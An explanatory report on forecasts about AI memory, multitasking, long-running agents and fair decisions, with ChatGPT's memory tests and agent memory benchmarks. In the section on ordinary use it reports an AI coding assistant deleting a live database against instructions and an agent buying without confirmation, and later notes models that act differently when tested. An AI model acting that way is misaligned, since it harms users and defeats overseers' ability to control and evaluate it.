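# How Soon AI Systems Could Remember, Multitask, Run Continuously and Decide Fairly

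## What is predicted and how to judge it

Conversational artificial intelligence (AI) came into wide use at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then, people who build and study such systems have forecast that AI will also recall what users have told it, handle several tasks at once, work around the clock and make large numbers of fair decisions. Some versions of each ability are much harder to achieve than others, so a forecast can look fulfilled in one sense and remain far off in another.

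Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a detailed version of three of the four predictions in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He described a future system that would carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own and would run as millions of copies, and he hoped that AI might make legal decisions more impartial. He thought such a system "could come as early as 2026", though it might also take much longer. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* kept the description of week-long tasks and millions of copies almost unchanged.

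### Models, agents and harnesses

Most of these forecasts concern language models. These programs learn to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and people use them to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in its network. Training adjusts the weights until the output is useful, and the developer then normally freezes them. Praising a chatbot's answer therefore changes none of its weights, according to Transformer's article *Teaching AI to learn*. Developers freeze the weights because new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and because users could easily push a model that adjusted itself to every conversation into bad behaviour.

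A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time: the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Several companies now offer windows of one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and Transformer puts two million at about 25 novels. Text outside the window affects the answer only if training has left a trace of it in the weights.

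An agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal step by step. It might open a file, run a program, read the result and choose the next action. The software around the model, called the harness, feeds it text, runs its actions and keeps its notes. When a chatbot appears to remember a user, the harness has usually saved notes in a separate database, searched for the relevant ones (a step called retrieval) and put them back into the context window. An agent's results depend on both the model and the harness, so the same model may do better or worse in a different harness.

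### The four expectations

Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a recipe in September. People who expect AI to have memory expect it to leave out nuts without being reminded. Stored notes are enough for that. Memory can also mean that experience changes the model's weights, and researchers call the general ability to improve in this way without losing earlier skills continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for agents, expresses both routes in one formula, (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), where θ is the weights, s is what the harness stores, e is new experience and U is the rule that updates the weights and the store. In an agent with frozen weights, only s changes. Forecasters disagree about how much that matters. As reported in *Transformer*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem"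 that would take more than a few years to solve, while the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubted that anyone needs a special solution, since larger systems with better workarounds may end up indistinguishable from ones that learn.

Multitasking would let a small firm have its customer emails, invoices and website all handled in one morning. Three copies of a model, each with its own context window, could do this. Amodei imagined millions of such copies, working separately or collaborating as people do. Separate jobs mainly require more computing power, but a shared job is harder because someone or something has to divide the work and fit the pieces together. Multitasking can also mean that one agent switches between jobs. It must then keep the details of each job apart in a single context window, or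 write notes and reload them at every switch. A demonstration with a thousand copies would not test this ability.

Amodei's idea of running continuously is an agent that pursues one goal for weeks, such as organising a conference from booking the hall to settling the last speaker's expenses. An early mistake in such a job stays in the work and can spoil what comes after. A customer-service chatbot also runs continuously in the sense of being available all day, but each conversation may last five minutes, and a mistake in one need not affect the next. Researchers track progress on long jobs with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

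The fourth expectation is that an AI system could decide, say, ten thousand housing-benefit claims more fairly than a hurried office does. Fair may mean consistent (identical claims get identical answers), accurate (the answers match the facts and the rules), or equal in who bears the errors (honest claimants in one district run no greater risk of a wrongful refusal than those in another). A program that refuses every claim is consistent but wrongly refuses every valid one. A program that is right 95% of the time can still make most of its wrongful refusals in one group. Statisticians also have several formal definitions of equal treatment, which can conflict.

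Amodei's hope rests largely on consistency. He called AI the first technology able to make broad, fuzzy judgements "in a repeatable and mechanical way", but said he did not propose to replace judges and was less confident here than about medicine. But in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task and found that the same model often succeeded on one run and failed on another, even with the deliberate randomness in its output switched off wherever the settings allowed. Many models were also sensitive to rewording of the instruction, so in a benefits office, a claimant's phrasing could affect the decision.

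### Three questions for every case

A single successful demonstration proves that something is possible under the conditions at the time, which is useful to know when others have called it impossible. It doesn't show how many attempts came before or how much help people gave.

One test of an AI agent is whether it works reliably. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites results from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The agent must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and a firm that could identify the reliable ones could use the agent for that part of the work.

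Better models have narrowed this gap less than one would expect from their scores. Across the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, accuracy rose a great deal, but reliability improved only moderately on customer service and barely on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Their reliability measure combines consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, and how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success. How much reliability a job needs depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its output but unacceptable running unattended.

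One test of an AI capability is whether it holds up in ordinary use. Rabanser and colleagues list products that failed in public after their makers had judged them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. Ordinary use adds strict permissions, a growing amount of stored material and irreversible consequences. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, identifies these as the conditions that separate an impressive demonstration from dependable work.

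### Which evidence counts for more

A vendor's own test ranks lowest as evidence, because the company picks the tasks, the harness and the number of attempts, and decides whether to publish at all. An independent benchmark is better because outsiders set the tasks and the scoring, and every system is tested on the same tasks. Benchmarks can still be flawed. Earlier checks had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A controlled experiment is the best way to learn what caused a result, because it changes one thing and holds the rest constant, for instance by giving the same work to people with and without an AI system.

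Field records, which are accounts of what a system did over weeks or months with real customers and real money, rank highest as evidence on timing because they come from the conditions the forecasts are about. They are also more valuable because some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific review. This ranking is only a default. Field records usually lack a comparison group, and when a company publishes only the flattering parts of its own deployment, the account deserves little more trust than a vendor's test.

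### How errors compound

If one failed step ruins a task, longer tasks are less likely to succeed. When each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time at 99.9%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model can complete a task of roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where s is the chosen success rate for the whole task and p is the chance of getting each step right. For a success rate of one half, that gives 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, hardly visible on a test of short questions, therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. The paper assumes that the chance of success is the same and independent at every step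 and that the model never corrects itself, but real agents depart from both assumptions.

An agent can recover from some errors, as when a coding agent runs a test, gets an error message and fixes the code. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, an agent that repairs none of its errors completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Repairing half of them raises that to about 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 90%. Models working unaided may repair far fewer. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 26.8% of its own errors and the strongest only 16.7% (*The Horizon Gap*, 2026). The strongest was still more accurate overall, because 94% of its answers were right initially, against 66% for GPT-3.5. These models are now old, and they lacked the help that an agent gets from running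 tests.

A model's earlier mistakes can also lead it to make more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked for a running total as new words came in. Almost every model got the first step right, but even the best of the ordinary models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the conversation history. The more they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Models that write out their reasoning before answering largely avoided the effect.

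Some steps are also riskier than others. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning puzzles, traces most failures to a few hard steps. An average success rate per step is then misleading. If 99 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 50% chance, the average is 99.5%, for which the rule predicts 61% success, but the true figure is 50%. The effect of job length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-source models and scored how much of each job the agents completed. On software jobs, the score fell from 0.90 for the shortest (up to five minutes of human work) to 0.44 for the longest (two hours or more), but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

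Engineers can also build the correction into the harness. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a fresh call of a fairly small model, discarded badly formed answers, and asked again until one answer led every other by k votes. Every move was correct. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one rival, the right one wins the vote with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ), so at 99% a lead of four votes leaves about one error in 96 million. The votes must be independent, because if the model keeps repeating the same mistake, the wrong answer can win. The puzzle also divides into tiny steps with one correct answer each, which is seldom true of office work.

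Researchers still dispute whether agents on realistic tasks follow the simple rule. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the data of METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that the risk seems to fall as a task proceeds. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the constant-risk model implies, and worse on short ones.

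Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves cannot show this. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones. The combined curve then flattens as though the risk of failure were falling, even if that risk is constant or rising within every task. Running the same task repeatedly helps to separate the two explanations. In METR's earlier set of runs, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling risk for the five leading models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the later set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The dispute matters most for work that demands near-certain success. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete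 half the time. Ord notes that for 99% success, two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths that differ by a factor of twenty.

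## ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

Executives at chatbot companies have predicted when AI systems will be able to remember. ChatGPT is a good product to check these predictions against, because OpenAI has rebuilt its memory twice since 2024 and tested each version.

### What Suleyman and Altman predicted

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, made three claims about memory in the autumn of 2024. In early October he told a conference in Seattle that he was "pretty sure" the next 18 months would bring "AIs with very good memory", as GeekWire reported. Microsoft had released a new version of its own assistant, Copilot, that same week, and it kept nothing from one session to the next. At another event that month he was more definite. "I'm really confident 2025 memory is done, permanent memory," he said, according to the transcript in Masters of Scale's *Is AI a new species?*

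The boldest claim came from Microsoft AI's CEO in an interview with the Indian outlet Times Techies, around the time of his first visit to India, which Microsoft (2024) dates to November. He spoke of "prototypes that we've been working on that have near infinite memory" and added that such a system "just doesn't forget". Fanatical Futurist, a blog that quotes the interview, and News Minimalist's *Microsoft AI CEO unveils plans for near-infinite memory technology by 2025* both present this as a prediction for 2025, but the quoted words contain no year, and a company can have a prototype long before it has a product.

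Suleyman argued on the Masters of Scale stage that assistants could already retrieve facts from the web accurately and would soon do the same with a "personal knowledge graph", a network of linked facts about one person. Users could add their documents, email and calendar. As an example, he said they could ask about something they had said three weeks earlier. His forecast relied on stored records and retrieval and required no change to a model's weights.

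At a 2025 event, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a larger ambition, a ChatGPT that holds the context of a person's entire life, according to Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*. On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, he said that even the best personal assistant can't remember every word a person has ever said, that no human has "infinite, perfect memory", and that AI is "definitely gonna be able to do that". The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* reported that OpenAI was working towards this point in 2026, but in the interview Altman said it was "still maybe not a 2026 thing". He called the memory of the time "very crude, very early" and compared it to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, by the podcast's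 host, Kantrowitz, doesn't mention a target year.

Both men had a commercial reason to talk up memory. Kantrowitz points out that if ChatGPT had a record of a user's past decisions and how they turned out, that user would find it very hard to switch to a competitor. Altman called personalisation "extremely sticky" in the same conversation.

### Three versions of the product

OpenAI launched memory in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of the latest version of memory, gives the example of a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". ChatGPT wrote a note during the conversation and carried it into later ones. It relied on strong cues such as the word "remember", so it could easily fail to save a nut allergy mentioned partway through a question about restaurants. Notes could also go out of date, still describing the trip as a plan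 after it was over.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and condenses what seems useful into memories. A passing remark can now affect later answers even if the user never asked ChatGPT to remember it. OpenAI says it kept the saved notes as well because the first version of dreaming was never good enough to serve as the whole memory.

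The current version, which OpenAI began to release on 4 June 2026, is built on dreaming. ChatGPT used to keep a list of separate facts, but it now keeps a profile in connected prose, with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The background process writes this profile from many conversations at once. Depending on the account, it may also use the user's files and connected apps, according to *Neue Memory-Funktion*, a guide to the feature in the Austrian magazine Kosmo. The model's weights stay frozen, as in the earlier versions.

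The process also revises the profile as dates pass, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from that trip asks for takeaway that is still open. With the outdated memory, ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5.19 on Sunday morning. With the revised memory, it suggests places near the user's home in California and gives their Saturday closing times.

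OpenAI says it had to cut the computing power that dreaming needs for free users to about a fifth before it could offer them a version that met its standards. Subscribers had already been using dreaming for some time. A forecast can therefore come true for paying customers a year or more before it does for everyone else.

Other assistants have similar memory features. Digital Trends describes a competitor of ChatGPT, which it doesn't name, that searches old conversations and builds a memory the user can view, edit, disable, export or replace. Microsoft added long-term memory to Copilot on 23 October 2025, according to a summary by the Indian accountancy institute ICAI (*Microsoft Unveils Copilot Fall Release 2025*).

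### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's memory on three kinds of prompt, and The Decoder reports the scores.

The factual recall test uses prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only with a fact from an earlier chat. For example, a user asks which products would work with "my photography setup" without describing the setup. An answer passes if it uses the relevant information correctly. The saved notes of 2024 scored 41.5%, the 2025 combination of notes and dreaming scored 67.9%, and the 2026 version scored 82.8%. Each new version cut the failure rate by a little under half.

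The preference test checks whether ChatGPT acts on what it has stored about a user's wishes. For example, a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones without mentioning their diet again. OpenAI counts three things as preferences: instructions about how to respond, such as never mentioning a certain person; personal constraints, such as a diet; and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco, which makes local suggestions more useful. The score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, but it combines all three kinds, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT would overlook a nut allergy, for example.

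The time test uses prompts where the right answer depends on how much time has passed, as in the example of the traveller who has come home. ChatGPT scored 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026.

OpenAI wrote these tests, ran them and marked the answers, so the results have the usual weaknesses of a vendor's own evidence. The company describes the tests by example, and it chose to measure the three abilities it was promoting at the launch. The upward trend is probably more trustworthy than the exact figures, since the company applied the same three aims to every version. But if a newer language model answered the questions in 2026, some of the improvement may have come from that model making better use of the same notes, not from better memory.

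As OpenAI describes them, the tests also don't check whether ChatGPT leaves out irrelevant memories, such as a user's divorce when the question is about tax software. Every prompt is one where some stored information should help. A system that mentioned every stored fact in every answer would be tiresome to use, but it might not score lower on these tests.

### When an answer needs several facts

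OpenAI's photography example shows why 82.8% is less reassuring when an answer depends on several facts. An underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can set the flash exposure automatically. The part must be compatible with the photographer's camera, waterproof housing and flash unit. If ChatGPT has an independent 82.8% chance of recalling each fact, its chance of recalling all three is 0.828³, or about 57%.

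The same calculation gives 31% for the 2025 version and 7% for the 2024 version. ChatGPT therefore improved about eightfold in two years on answers that need three facts, while its recall test score doubled. To get all three facts right in 95% of answers, it would still need to recall each one 98.3% of the time.

Misses are probably not independent. The photographer may well have mentioned the camera, housing and flash in one conversation, and the background process may then have kept all three or none. If 82.8% is the right rate for each fact, the chance of a complete answer is between 48.4%, if no two misses ever occur together, and 82.8%, if they always do. The rate for a single fact may be higher, though, because OpenAI scored whole answers and some of its prompts may have needed several facts.

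The consequences of a memory failure also vary. If ChatGPT has no record of the housing, it may give a general answer or ask, and the photographer loses a minute. If it still has the old housing on record, the photographer may buy a part that doesn't fit.

### What still goes wrong

By OpenAI's own measure, ChatGPT still answers about one in four time-sensitive questions incorrectly. Trips are easy to keep current because they have dates, so the process can work out that a July trip is over. Many other changes have no date attached, and someone who leaves a job or gives up a diet may never mention it to ChatGPT, which then has no basis for updating the profile. Digital Trends reports that on LoCoMo, an academic benchmark of long conversations, language models trailed people most on questions about timing and sequence.

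ChatGPT can also recall facts without the connections between them. The Digital Trends article gives the example of an assistant that has a record of Julie approving a budget but has missed that she moved to a different role three weeks ago. The assistant still presents her decision as current, although her move made a new budget necessary. Its answer is wrong even though each stored fact was true when recorded. The article promotes a competing memory system from the company Vertus, so its claim that Vertus has solved the problem deserves little weight, but the problem is real. A prose profile can explain how one fact affects another, but the background process still has to detect the connection, and the two facts may come from chats weeks apart.

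Automatic memory has introduced errors that were less likely in saved notes. Users mostly decided what ChatGPT stored when they dictated their notes, but the background process now infers facts about them, and some of its inferences are wrong. It can record a user as a keen handyman after a week of looking up repair guides, or a visitor as a resident after a search for places near a holiday destination, according to *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, an article in the Austrian newspaper *Heute*.

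Even a correct memory can do harm if ChatGPT uses it where the user doesn't want it. In OpenAI's own demonstration, a user asks for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT recommends the city's hawker centres, large halls of cheap food stalls. With memory, it ranks them last of five suggestions because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. It builds most of the trip around wildlife and photography instead. This may be what the user wants, but if the remark about seating came from one bad lunch, they would miss one of the best-known things to do in Singapore, perhaps without realising why.

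### What users can see and delete

Users can open a summary of their memories in ChatGPT's settings, or ask the chatbot what it has stored. *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026), a guide from the Brazilian magazine Exame, lists three ways to fix an error: type a correction, select part of the summary and overwrite it, or mark an item so that ChatGPT doesn't mention it again. The summary gives only the highlights, so it may omit some of what ChatGPT has stored. Some answers have an icon that lists the chats, notes or files used to produce them, though OpenAI says the list can be incomplete.

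Making ChatGPT forget something is harder, because it stores chats and memories separately, and deleting a chat doesn't automatically delete a memory that came from it. Someone who erases a conversation about a medical test might still get answers that reflect it. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports from OpenAI's help pages that the memory summary can remain for another 30 days.

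Switching memory off leaves the old chats in place, so ChatGPT can extract the same information from them again if the user switches memory back on, as Kosmo explains. To remove a fact as completely as possible, a user has to delete the memory and every source of it, including archived chats, files and material in connected apps. Few people are likely to keep track of all these sources. The simplest precaution is a temporary chat, which creates no memories, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons.

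According to Exame, turning memory off doesn't stop OpenAI from using a person's chats to improve its models, because a separate setting controls that. Chats used this way could affect the weights of a later model that serves everyone.

### How the forecasts turned out

Suleyman's 18 months ended in early April 2026, when ChatGPT was still using its 2025 memory. That memory recalled facts in about two-thirds of OpenAI's tests and got only about half of the time-sensitive questions right, which few people would call very good. But it would usually have handled Suleyman's everyday example of asking about something from three weeks earlier.

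Suleyman's claim that memory would be "done" in 2025 was wrong. Altman called ChatGPT's memory crude that December, and OpenAI rebuilt it six months later. The word "permanent" is more accurate if it only means that information lasts from one session to the next. ChatGPT could already do that when Suleyman spoke, and Copilot could by the end of 2025.

ChatGPT does not yet have near-infinite memory that "just doesn't forget." OpenAI has chosen a different design, in which dreaming condenses conversations and does not automatically keep every detail. A company can store every chat a user has ever had, so the hard part is deciding which few lines from several years of chats belong in the context window and whether they are still true.

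Altman gave no date for the memory he described, which would cover every email, every document and small preferences that the user never thought to mention. The 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory moves towards this by drawing on connected apps and treating some facts as implied preferences, but it still fails on about one in six factual prompts.

OpenAI's releases have come a little over a year apart, and each has removed about 45% of the misses in factual recall. If that continued, the miss rate would fall below 1% after five more releases, in late 2031. This is a rough guess based on only three scores from the company's own test. The remaining misses may be harder to remove than the earlier ones, or a different method may remove them sooner. The projection also covers only factual recall. On preferences, such as avoiding nuts in a recipe, ChatGPT still failed 28.7% of the time in June 2026.

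## Tests of whether memory makes agents better at their work

OpenAI's tests measure how often ChatGPT uses a stored fact in a single answer. Agents need memory for longer jobs. An agent that buys a camera on Monday has to remember which model it bought when it orders a lens on Thursday. Ideally, it also learns from the first order and makes fewer mistakes on the second. Several research groups published tests of this kind of work in 2026. Agents did badly on most of them, though some of the tests can't separate poor memory from other causes of failure.

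### How an agent stores and finds records

An agent's external memory is the store of records that its harness keeps and searches. Wolff and Bennati (2026), in *Cost and Accuracy of Long-Term Memory in Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, fed conversations to several memory systems one message at a time. Plain retrieval stores the simplest records, which are pieces of the original text. Other systems first have a language model pick out the useful facts, so ten messages about a late parcel might become "the customer has moved to Leeds". The commercial system Mem0 then compares each new fact with similar ones on file and adds it, updates or deletes an old record, or does nothing. Some systems also store a graph of how people, places and events relate to each other.

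To search by meaning, the harness uses an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The harness converts the new request in the same way and scores each record by its cosine similarity to the request:

similarity = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Here q is the request's vector and r is the record's. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and a request for a camera lens had the vector (0.8, 0.6). A record of the camera purchase at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and a record of a lunch order at (0.6, −0.8) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The harness sorts the records by score and pastes the text of only the top ones into the context window, so the model does not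 receive the rest. Wolff and Bennati's set-up fetched 20 records per search and allowed up to four searches per question.

A record can matter to a task without resembling the request. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had bought a compact soundbar and then needed a wall mount for the television. The shop's rules barred low-profile mounts for anyone with a compact soundbar. The harness used BM25, an older method that ranks records by the words they share with the request. It returned text about mounts but not the soundbar purchase, and the agent bought a low-profile mount. The same model chose correctly when it had the whole history in its context window.

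### Retrieval or the whole history

Pasting the whole history into the context window keeps everything, but the model has to reread it all each time. Suppose an agent works through 100 sessions of 2,000 tokens each. If it rereads all earlier sessions at the start of each new one, it reads 9.9 million tokens of history in total. If it instead retrieves twenty 100-token records each time, it reads 200,000, about a fiftieth as many. The gap widens as the history grows, and eventually the history no longer fits in the window.

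Retrieval doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. On LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations, Wolff and Bennati compared retrieval with giving the model the whole conversation. Plain retrieval, Mem0 and the whole conversation scored between 77% and 81%, and the whole conversation scored lower than Mem0. Two systems that use graphs, Graphiti and cognee, scored only 55% to 56%, mainly because their searches missed records. Mem0, which calls a language model to process what it saves, cost 8.4 times as much to run as plain retrieval. The comparison is independent, whereas most results in this field come from the companies selling the systems. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write the answers, so a newer model might handle the whole conversation better.

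Extra text can distract a model from the detail it needs. In one of the tasks that He and colleagues set, a traveller wanted a breakfast priced within 10% of her friend's $48 lunch. An agent with a short summary of the earlier plans found a $45 restaurant, while an agent with the full history, almost seven times as long, chose one at $19. But in another task the summary left out the trip's dates and starting point, and the agent searched for flights from the wrong city. In their tests, the same model was slower with retrieval and memory systems, averaging 90 to 133 seconds per session depending on the system, compared with 74 seconds with the full history.

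### What the older tests measure

LoCoMo contains ten conversations that average 600 messages each and span up to 32 sessions. Its questions cover single facts, facts from several sessions, the timing of events and general knowledge, and some are trick questions. LongMemEval uses longer histories, of about 115,000 tokens. It tests whether a system can find information, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, keep track of facts that change, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

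A high score on these tests may not carry over to work because most of the questions need very little of the history. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's depend on no more than two earlier sessions. A question such as "Which camera did I buy?" also resembles the record that answers it, so a search finds that record easily. The instruction "order a lens" doesn't mention the camera, so the agent has to work out that it needs to know which one the user has. A wrong purchase can also make every later purchase wrong, whereas a wrong answer on LoCoMo loses one mark.

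### Linked tasks in MemoryArena

MemoryArena, a benchmark by He and colleagues, tests agents' memory through their actions. Each of its 701 tasks is split into sessions, and later sessions depend on what happened in earlier ones.

In the 150 shopping tasks, an agent buys six products that must go together. If it bought a gel cleanser in the first session, for example, it needs an astringent toner in the second. In the 270 travel tasks, one person's trip is already planned, and five to eight others join with requests that refer to each other's plans, as Jasmine's did. In the 221 search tasks, the agent looks for something that must meet a growing list of conditions. The last 60 tasks come from research papers in mathematics and physics. The agent proves or derives one step per session and needs the earlier results for later steps.

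The researchers tested the same small OpenAI model with its whole history, with five dedicated memory systems including Mem0, and with four kinds of retrieval. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Task | Whole history | Memory systems (average of five) | Retrieval (average of four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 6% | 15% | 19% |
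| Mathematics | 21% | 16% | 23% |
| Physics | 50% | 33% | 48% |

Retrieval and memory systems helped most with web search, where the history often passed 120,000 tokens. Elsewhere they made little difference or made results worse. He and colleagues suggest this is because the model wasn't trained to use these systems, and because the fragments they return are harder to follow than the original sequence. The physics results come from only 20 tasks, so each task is worth five points.

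Mem0 completed 13% of the tasks on average across the five rows, although it scored at least 77% on LoCoMo in Wolff and Bennati's test. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models, but the gap is so wide that the LoCoMo score is not much of a guide to this kind of work.

All the systems did worse in later sessions. In the travel tasks, an agent with the whole history met 48% of requests that depended on nobody else's plans, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four dependencies. The agent had access to every earlier plan, so lost records can't explain the decline.

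Some of the low scores come from requiring the agent to get every part of a task right. With the whole history, the agent got 58% of individual purchases right. If each purchase had an independent 58% chance, it would get all six right about 4% of the time, even with no memory problem. The travel tasks are stricter still. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team also tested, met 89% of the travellers' individual requests with the whole history but didn't complete any group's plans.

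He and colleagues then approximated a perfect memory by giving the agent the correct results of all earlier sessions and short notes on how to reach them. The completion rate rose by about 2 percentage points in shopping, 5 in both travel and web search, and 16 in mathematics. Better records would help, but these models would still fail most of the tasks because they don't use the records well. Stronger models would probably gain more from the same memory.

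### When memory pays for itself

MemoryArena's main comparison doesn't include an agent without memory, so it can't measure how much memory contributes overall. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) includes such an agent. Its benchmark, MERIT, consists of short tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. For example, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to pay it in a later session. Neither the new request nor the agent's tools contain the amount. An automatic check confirms that the needed information is missing from both in every task.

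Without memory, the agent completed none of the tasks that depended on an earlier session but at least 83% of those that didn't. With memory, it completed between 55% and 100% of the dependent tasks at the easiest level. Memory caused the improvement, since the model, tools and tasks were the same both times.

The researchers also measured the cost of every memory operation. On the easiest customer-support tasks, a session cost 0.046 cents without memory, 0.066 cents with a store of extracted facts and 0.126 cents with the whole history. Rereading the whole history was the least economical option in every field, and the best option improved success 2.7 to 3.9 times as much per dollar. Memory still paid for itself if a completed task was worth a fraction of a cent. Real work would favour memory less, because Mishra and Mishra designed the tasks to be impossible without it, whereas an employee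 who forgets a refund amount can usually ask.

Agents often failed to use the right record even when they had it. When retrieval put the latest value of a changed fact into the context window, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. The true figure may be a little higher, because a human check of 100 cases found seven in which the agent had used the fact but the automatic count missed it. Results also depended heavily on how the memory system was built. When Mishra and Mishra replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts with a language model, success on the middle level of the IT tasks fell from 100% to 40%.

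### Facts that have changed

Retrieval has particular trouble with facts that change. In MERIT's hardest tasks, a customer and an agent agree on a refund and later revise it. The agent with retrieval completed between 35% and 70% of these tasks, depending on the field, because the old and new amounts resemble the request equally well and the similarity score doesn't favour the newer one. An agent with a store that overwrites old facts completed 75% to 100%, and an agent given the whole history, which shows the order of events, completed 95% to 100%. Combining retrieval with the overwriting store did worse than the store alone, because retrieval brought the old values back.

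Uddin and colleagues tested this over much longer periods with Memora, which simulates a week, a month or a quarter of chats with ten invented people. The quarterly version averages almost 2,000 sessions per person, and 37% of the changes to what the system should remember are updates or deletions. The questions ask the system to recall information, reason about it or recommend something. For each question, the team lists the facts that the answer should include and the outdated facts that it should leave out. The score is

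max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

where P is the share of required facts in the answer, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts on both lists. Suppose a question has four required facts and two outdated ones. An answer with three of the required facts and one outdated fact scores 0.75 − (1/3 × 0.5), or about 0.58. An ordinary test would give it 0.75.

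Memory systems were better than language models alone at recalling facts, but all of them got worse as the history grew. A-Mem had the best recall score over a week, 72 out of 100, but scored only 41 over a quarter. Reasoning scores were very low, with a best of 11 over a quarter. The memory systems also lost more points for using outdated facts over a quarter than over a week. All the systems used GPT-4o mini to write their answers, so the results are a poor guide to what a current model could do with the same records.

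Uddin and colleagues examined 75 wrong answers, including 25 bad recommendations. Sixteen of those recommendations relied on outdated preferences. For example, the system might suggest a biography to someone who had moved on to contemporary fiction. Most of the other errors came from missing records. After a user had logged several expenses, for instance, the system might say that the user was within budget without working out how much was left.

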